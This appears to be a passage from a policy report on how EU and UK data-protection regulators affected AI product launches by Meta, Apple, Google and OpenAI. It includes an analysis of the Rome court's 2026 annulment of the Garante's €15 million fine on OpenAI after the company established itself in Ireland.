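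Comparing a single plan in the EU and Britain removes most of these differences. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts in both markets, after requests from the DPC and the ICO. It announced on 13 September, 91 days after the pause, that it would go ahead in Britain. It made the same announcement for the EU 304 days after the pause. Both regulators got Meta to make it simpler for users to object, and neither approved the training.

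Even here, the legal procedures differed. The DPC waited months for an opinion from the EDPB because authorities in other countries can object to its decisions. The ICO does not go through those procedures, which Britain dropped when it left the EU. In the Meta case, the same duties led to a longer delay in the EU than in Britain, but this may be due more to the number of authorities that had to agree than to the attitude of Irish officials.

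GovAI did not record whether any government had opposed its regulator, so the study can't measure the effect of a clash. Its headline figures also treat the EU as a single market, which would hide any difference between Italy after Salvini's attack and its neighbours. British ministers replaced the head of their competition authority in January 2025, but that authority does not enforce privacy law, the main barrier in GovAI's data, and delays fell in the EU as well. The launch records therefore provide no evidence that ministers brought models to Britain sooner.

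### What the Irish regulator changed before launch

The DPC's records of its voluntary supervision before launch show some of what developers changed to be ready on time, which release dates cannot show.

On 25 September 2026 the DPC published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, its report on the roughly 180 AI products and services it supervised between 2021 and 2025. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The products included language models, age checks, facial recognition and recommender systems, from companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Airbnb and TikTok. The list also includes DeepSeek, which told Italy's Garante in January 2025 that the GDPR did not apply to it, so being on the list doesn't prove that a company cooperated as fully as the others.

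Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, told a conference in May 2026 that AI accounted for a quarter of the regulator's dealings with companies and that 79% of those AI dealings concerned generative products, according to Linkomies. At that rate, about 142 of the 180 products would be generative, though Ryan may have been describing a different period.

The DPC's most common complaint was that companies did not tell people enough. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that transparency came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions. Some companies had a reason for saying little, since a system that detects fraud works less well if criminals know about it. The DPC holds that a company must explain itself before it starts using people's data, and that a good explanation later does not make up for silence. It also objected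 to notices that were hard to find or attached to features that people rarely open.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in its June 2025 award application that it had made 97 recommendations to companies before they began processing data. In the cases it has described in detail, it got companies that planned to train a model, such as LinkedIn and Meta, to filter out some data and improve their notices, while companies that planned to launch a finished product mostly changed what users read.

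A customer service chatbot from Etsy, the online marketplace, belongs to the second group. Etsy bought the technology from another company, trained the chatbot on its own help articles and set it up not to hold general conversations. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) discussed the launch with Etsy in March 2025 and sent recommendations in June, because it would not have been clear to users what data the chatbot collected or how long Etsy kept it. Etsy put a link to an explanation on the opening screen and stated the storage period for chat transcripts in its privacy policy. The chatbot went live in September, according to the DPC.

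Supervision does not always delay a product. The DPC spent months reviewing ChatGPT Agent, but the review ran alongside OpenAI's development work, and the product reached the EU at most two weeks after its American launch on 17 July 2025. Google briefed the DPC on Bard too late for a parallel review, which delayed the EU launch by four weeks.

The DPC is describing its own success, and one of the documents was a prize entry. It has not published the plans as companies first submitted them, so outsiders can't tell which changes a company would have made anyway. Its account does agree with what happened in public. The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026) reports that Dale Sunderland, one of the three commissioners, said companies had mostly accepted the recommendations and the DPC had gone to court where they had not, as with X.

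### Products withheld without an order

Meta, Apple and Google each kept a prominent AI product out of the EU in 2024, although no authority had ordered them to. The dates below come from the companies.

| Product | First release | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | 14 May 2024 | 15 August 2024 | 26 March 2025, in eight countries |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models for images | 25 September 2024 | Same day | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU |
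| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | 28 October 2024 | Same day, in American English | 31 March 2025 |

#### Meta

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would hold back the EU release of its next Llama models, which could handle images and sound as well as text. AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024) reported the decision about a month after the DPC asked Meta to pause its training. BTW Media's *Meta pauses EU AI model rollout amid regulatory concerns* quotes Meta blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta told Axios that the difficulty was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. It said it would release the models in Britain, where the law was almost identical but it saw less uncertainty.

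The worry had some basis, because in July 2024 it was unclear whether European regulators would consider a model trained on public posts unlawful to use. The European Data Protection Board did not give its view until December.

But the licence was a strange way to deal with a privacy risk. It barred European companies and programmers from using the image models, but let Europeans use products that others had built with them. A company in Ohio could sell an app containing the model in Germany, while a company in Berlin could not. If Meta had trained the models unlawfully on Europeans' data, this rule would have done nothing to help them. It mainly affected European businesses, which were also the most likely to complain to their governments.

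The timing is also consistent with a campaign. Meta joined the open letter blaming European regulators for uncertainty over training data six days before it released the models. In June, Max Schrems of noyb had compared Meta's attitude to collective punishment and said the company could have gone ahead at any time by asking users for consent. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4, released in April 2025, even though the EDPB had explained how a developer could rely on legitimate interests.

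#### Apple

Apple said in June 2024 that it would keep Apple Intelligence, a set of writing, image and assistant features, off European iPhones that year. It blamed the DMA, which requires Apple to let rivals' products work with its operating systems, and said this could weaken users' security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, suggested instead that Apple was trying to shut out competitors, according to BTW Media.

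Apple's choice of which devices to withhold the features from partly supports its account. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs from October 2024 but not on iPhones or iPads. The DMA's special duties covered the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's. If Apple had only wanted to annoy Brussels, it would have had no reason to treat the Mac differently.

The pattern does not show that the legal risk was as serious as Apple said. The DMA had not changed when the features reached European iPhones, five months after their American release. Versions in French, German and other languages came out at the same time, so language support may explain part of the delay for many Europeans, but not for those willing to use the features in English.

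#### Google

Google's reasons for launching later in Europe are harder to establish. AI Overviews reached Britain 93 days after the United States, and the first EU countries 316 days after. Google later blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and legal uncertainty for bringing AI features to Europe up to a year late. The DMA forbids Google to favour its own services in search results, and a summary at the top of the page could be seen as doing that.

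Yet Google launched AI Overviews in the EU one week after the Commission had told the company, in preliminary findings, that Google Search broke that rule. The first eight countries did not include France, whose competition authority had fined Google €250 million a year earlier, partly for using publishers' articles to train Bard without telling them. This suggests that Google considered individual regulators as well as the text of EU law.

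#### Were the delays a political gesture?

The Commission declined to debate the companies' motives. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it does not comment on individual decisions and that anyone who obeys EU law is welcome, BTW Media reported.

A company can have a real legal worry and also see political value in acting on it publicly, so evidence for one motive is not evidence against the other. The best test of a political motive is whether the company held out until it got what it asked for. Apple and Google did not, since both launched in the EU in March 2025, eight months before the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus and without any change to the DMA. The case for a political motive is strongest for Meta, which held out longer with its image models. But Meta also launched its text-only assistant across the EU that March, having trained it without European users' posts.

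GovAI found no strong evidence that laws other than privacy law caused delays, while Apple and Google both blamed the DMA. This difference may arise because Apple is not among the four developers GovAI studied, and because the study relies partly on reasons that the companies gave. For the same reasons, GovAI's data cannot settle whether the DMA caused delays.

All three companies found reasons to hold products back while regulators and their own governments were on the same side, or at least not in open dispute. In Apple's case, the Commission enforces the DMA itself, and Vestager was attacking Apple. In Meta's case, the Irish government is not on record as criticising the DPC.

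## Court records on OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and the annulled fine

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the way it had launched ChatGPT. By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, and the Irish DPC had become its lead authority under the one-stop-shop. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine because the Garante should have handed the case to the DPC. The change of regulator therefore spared OpenAI the fine, though it is less clear that OpenAI set up the subsidiary for that purpose.

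### How the dates line up

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. It has no office in the EU |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug exposes some users' data |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI reports the data breach to the DPC but not to the Garante |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates OpenAI Ireland Ltd |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data |
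| End of 2023 | OpenAI emails European users that the Irish company will take over their accounts on 15 February |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante decides on the fine, which it announces on 20 December |
| 18 March 2026 | The Rome court annuls the fine |

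Most of these dates come from the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, and from the Garante's decision. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office* describes the email.

OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary 328 days before 15 February 2024, although accounts of the case often treat that date as the day the company was created, as does one passage of the judgment. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that incorporation alone does not create an establishment under the GDPR. The judge treated the DPC's formal recognition as the point when OpenAI acquired one.

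### What the Garante fined

The fine covered five breaches:

- OpenAI did not tell the Garante about the data breach, which affected 440 people in Italy.
- It could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training on personal data before it launched ChatGPT.
- Its privacy notice told non-users nothing about training and did not make clear to users that OpenAI trained on their conversations.
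- It had no way of checking users' ages.
- It ran the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023 without first agreeing the content.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online.

OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans discovered it and used it as a service. Garante Privacy replied that the test is whether the company intended to offer a service, and that a free, simple website open to the whole world made this intention evident. OpenAI finished the first draft of its legal assessment 86 days after the launch.

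For the second breach, the Garante punished OpenAI only for failing to choose a legal basis for the training in time. It left the DPC to decide whether legitimate interests, the basis OpenAI eventually chose, could justify the training, because OpenAI was still relying on that basis. So even if the court had upheld the fine, that would not have settled whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. The original charges also covered ChatGPT's false statements about people, but the fine did not. The Garante probably referred that charge to the DPC as well.

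OpenAI had accepted the 2023 stop order without suing, but it challenged the fine. That fits the expectation that developers will go to court more often over fines than over lost access to customers. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. The guarantee lapsed when the court annulled the fine.

### Why the court annulled the fine

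OpenAI gave ten grounds for its challenge. The judge, Damiana Colla, ruled only on the first, that the Garante had no power to decide the case. She reasoned as follows:

1. ChatGPT's use of personal data affected people in several countries, so the one-stop-shop applied once OpenAI had an establishment in the EU.
2. The GDPR does not say what happens if a company creates that establishment while a case is under way. The EDPB's Opinion 8/2019 does. It is not binding law, but the judge treated it as authoritative guidance.
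3. Under the opinion, competence can move to another authority until the first one reaches a final decision, and pending cases move with it.
4. The Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024 but had made no final decision by 15 February. It therefore had to send the case to Dublin.
5. None of the exceptions applied. The case was not purely Italian, the fine was not an urgent provisional measure, and the DPC had not declined to act.

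The Garante had argued that only part of the case had to move to the DPC. It distinguished completed violations from those still continuing when the DPC became the lead authority. For example, OpenAI had 72 hours to report the data breach, so in the Garante's view that violation was complete on 23 March 2023. A misleading privacy notice breaks the law for as long as it stays online. The Garante sent the continuing matters to Dublin and fined OpenAI for the completed ones.

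The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. The Garante relied on a paragraph in which the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to" continuing infringements. The judge took "mainly" as a remark about which cases are most common, which did not exclude the others. She also objected that authorities and companies would often disagree about whether a breach was complete. A court would then have to examine the substance of each breach to find out whether the authority could act. Two authorities might also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here.

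The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of a breach should determine who may punish it. The judge answered that the law was the same but the facts had changed, because OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU. She added that other authorities investigating the same conduct had sent their files to Dublin after February 2024.

The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, because it decided the case on the first ground and did not need to consider the other nine. It divided the legal costs between the parties because the case raised new questions.

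### Whether anyone can still judge the launch

Legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) make the main criticism of the judgment in *Establish, Then Escape?*. They accept that the court explained why the Garante lost its power to act but argue that it never explained how the DPC gained that power. A lead authority's power comes from the establishment on its territory, and the launch-period conduct was over before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. If the DPC cannot act either, no authority can act on that conduct.

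The data breach that OpenAI did not report to the Italian authority is the clearest example. The deadline to report it passed a day before OpenAI incorporated the Irish company. If the case belongs to the DPC, it would have to decide whether OpenAI should have notified the Italian authority of a breach that OpenAI had reported to the DPC.

The GDPR's wording partly supports the critics. Its definition of cross-border processing, which the judgment quotes, refers to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU. OpenAI had no such establishment in 2022, so on a strict reading its launch was not cross-border processing, and each national authority kept its own powers. However, the Garante weakened that argument by describing the processing as cross-border.

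The Garante's approach also has a precedent. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined TikTok €750,000 for giving Dutch children a privacy notice in English. TikTok had set up in Ireland during the investigation, and the Dutch authority kept the part of the case about a breach that had already ended and passed the rest to the DPC. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce likewise mentioned only continuing breaches when it noted in May 2024 that authorities should transfer their cases. The judgment does not discuss either example.

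Christakis and Monga go too far when they write that the court erased the distinction "without examining it". The judge gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction, but she did not consider the five breaches one by one.

The best argument for the court's reading is the text of the opinion, which sends "every pending proceeding" to the new lead authority and makes no exception for completed breaches. That authority can also enforce a decision more easily because the company is on its territory. ADVANT Nctm concludes that the case "merely changes hands" and expects the DPC to take up the Garante's allegations.

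The court's rule also protects a company from multiple penalties for one launch. If all 30 national authorities in the European Economic Area had kept their own cases and each fined OpenAI €15 million, the fines would have totaled €450 million. Each fine would have concerned a different country's residents, but OpenAI made the same decisions for all of them. Theodore Christakis, one of the judgment's two critics, had questioned whether even the single Italian fine was proportionate. The Italian fine was three quarters of the €20 million penalty imposed on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

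The court probably read the EDPB's opinion correctly on when a case must move to a new lead authority. But the EDPB was mainly trying to prevent two authorities from claiming the same case, and it did not consider conduct that ended before the new lead authority had any connection with the company. Christakis and Monga suggest putting that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer could bind every authority. The DPC could also test the point by deciding the launch case itself.

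#### Whether the Garante appealed

The Garante received the ruling on 19 March 2026 and said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons, which became public on 28 May. It could appeal only to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. In June PPC Land still considered an appeal possible, and ADVANT Nctm's commentary of 17 June mentions no appeal. None is known to have followed.

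The Garante's time to appeal may have run out. Italian law normally allows six months after a judgment is filed, not counting August. The judge signed this one on 23 March, so the deadline would have passed in late October if the court filed it that day. If the court filed it only when the reasons became public, the Garante has until late December.

#### A race between regulator and developer

Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that the Garante barred in January 2025, to show how far the Rome court's reasoning could reach. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately because it has no EU establishment. If it opened one and had it recognised a month before the first authority issued a fine, that fine and all the pending ones would be invalid under the court's reasoning.

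The tactic works only if the developer sets up a genuine EU office before the regulator decides. The Garante had 322 days between its stop order and the DPC's recognition of OpenAI Ireland, and it took 302 of them to open formal proceedings. A fine decided within those 322 days would not have been annulled on this ground. The ruling gives authorities a reason to decide quickly, and gives developers without an EU office a reason to answer slowly while they set one up.

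This tactic works much less well against stop orders. The Garante blocked ChatGPT's use of Italians' data ten days after the bug, and no developer could open a genuine office that fast. The judgment does not affect the 2023 order, and an authority can still issue a similar one against a developer with no EU establishment.

### Why OpenAI went to Ireland

OpenAI incorporated its Irish company six days before the Garante's order and nine days before Matteo Salvini first attacked that order, so neither event can explain the decision to set it up. OpenAI told the Garante that it was already preparing the subsidiary when it learned of the data breach. The only evidence for this is OpenAI's own statement, but its behaviour fits. It was already treating the Irish regulator, the DPC, as its own when it reported the breach there the day before the subsidiary existed. It later said it had assumed the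 DPC would inform the other authorities.

OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary before the Garante's order, so it was not reacting to the Garante, but it may still have wanted one regulator instead of 30. OpenAI and its outside lawyers had been working on GDPR documents since January 2023, and the rule that a new establishment brings a single lead authority had been public since 2019.

Recognition came 20 days after the Garante opened formal proceedings, but this timing is less suspicious than it first looks, because OpenAI had told its users before it received the charges that the Irish company would take over on 15 February. OpenAI did know that the Garante's inquiry was continuing, since it had received a second set of questions in October 2023. It may have wanted recognition before any decision arrived, but there is no evidence that it rushed.

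OpenAI announced a small Dublin office in September 2023. Tong's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI to open Dublin office* reported that it would not be the company's European headquarters and would have no executive in charge at first. Five months later, the office was enough to give OpenAI a lead authority, though experts cited in ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* still had questions about the American parent company's influence.

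Two days before the DPC recognised the subsidiary, the EDPB adopted its stricter opinion on main establishments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*. The opinion did not prevent the recognition because OpenAI Ireland was the company's only EU establishment.

OpenAI's own explanation was commercial. In its announcement, OpenAI said the Dublin team would work on operations, safety, sales, security engineering and legal matters, and offered to support the government's national AI strategy. Sam Altman, the chief executive, praised Ireland's "talented workforce" and its support for innovation. There were other ordinary reasons:

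- Ireland's tax rules are favourable to large companies.
- The coming AI Act would require companies with EU users to have a presence there, according to Sifted's *OpenAI picks Dublin for its first EU office*. In the final law, a developer outside the EU can meet this duty by appointing a representative, so the Act alone did not require an office.
- Google, Meta, TikTok and X already had their European headquarters in Dublin, as International Business Times' *OpenAI's Dublin office is its first base inside the European Union* noted, so experienced staff were available.

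Google and Meta came to Dublin years before the GDPR applied, so they cannot have chosen it for the one-stop-shop rule, which was well known by the time OpenAI arrived. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe* (2023) pointed out that a company without a European headquarters could face privacy cases anywhere in the EU. The Dublin vacancies it listed included a privacy program manager, a privacy software engineer and a senior lawyer. A company needs such staff both to comply with the law and to show that its office is genuine, so the vacancies don't show why OpenAI chose Dublin.

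The Irish government welcomed OpenAI, and Simon Coveney, then enterprise minister, said its presence could help support AI research in Ireland. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens Dublin office to better understand the EU* quotes the head of the state investment agency describing Ireland as a hub for digital companies' regulatory and administrative work. A government that advertises this has an interest in keeping companies content with its regulator, but that is not evidence that the government influences the DPC.

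Along with these commercial reasons, the wish for a single regulator almost certainly influenced OpenAI's decision, but any EU country would have provided one. The accusation of forum shopping is stronger if OpenAI chose Ireland because it expected the DPC to be lenient.

### Whether Ireland is the lenient choice

The DPC had a reputation for leniency when OpenAI moved. CPO Magazine said it was known for mild penalties and very slow investigations, and Fortune called it generally friendly to large technology companies.

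The figure critics cite most comes from noyb, which says the DPC has collected only 0.6% of the billions of euros in fines it has announced against large American companies. That is poor evidence of leniency, because much of the money is tied up in appeals, and a company can appeal against a severe fine as easily as a mild one. Italy's fine on OpenAI and the €746 million fine that Luxembourg's authority imposed on Amazon also brought in nothing, and courts annulled both in the same month. PPC Land reports that courts across Europe have annulled or are still reviewing about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. To show that Ireland is unusual, noyb would have to compare its collection rate with those of other countries on cases of similar size.

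The DPC issued the largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion against Meta for transferring data to the United States, but only after the EDPB instructed it to impose a fine. The EDPB also made it substantially raise its proposed fine on WhatsApp. These interventions are better evidence of leniency than the collection figure, because they show the difference between what the DPC wanted to do and what the other authorities thought was appropriate in the same cases. Complaints that the DPC is slow are also legitimate. noyb complained about Meta on the day the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and the dispute over whether the DPC had to investigate further lasted until the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025.

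Niamh Sweeney's appointment as the DPC's third commissioner in 2025 added to the criticism, because she had worked for Meta for almost eight years and had led Facebook's public policy team in Ireland. noyb said Europe now had "a US big tech lobbyist policing US big tech". The appointment cannot have attracted OpenAI, which had moved more than a year earlier. Sweeney is also one of three commissioners, and the DPC took its firm stance against training on private messages more than a year into her term. A conflict of interest could still affect decisions that the DPC never announces, such as not opening an inquiry.

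The DPC has been much stricter about products and training plans than about past conduct. It took X to court and got Meta to pause training on public posts for almost a year. It also opened inquiries into Google's and X's training, but had not announced a final decision in either by the time it reported on 2025.

The move therefore gave OpenAI a regulator that might delay a new product but was unlikely to punish an old one quickly. The DPC still supervised the company, as its review of ChatGPT Agent showed. But it has been slow to punish past conduct such as the launch of ChatGPT. It has held other authorities' files on the launch since 2024 and had not published a decision by June 2026.
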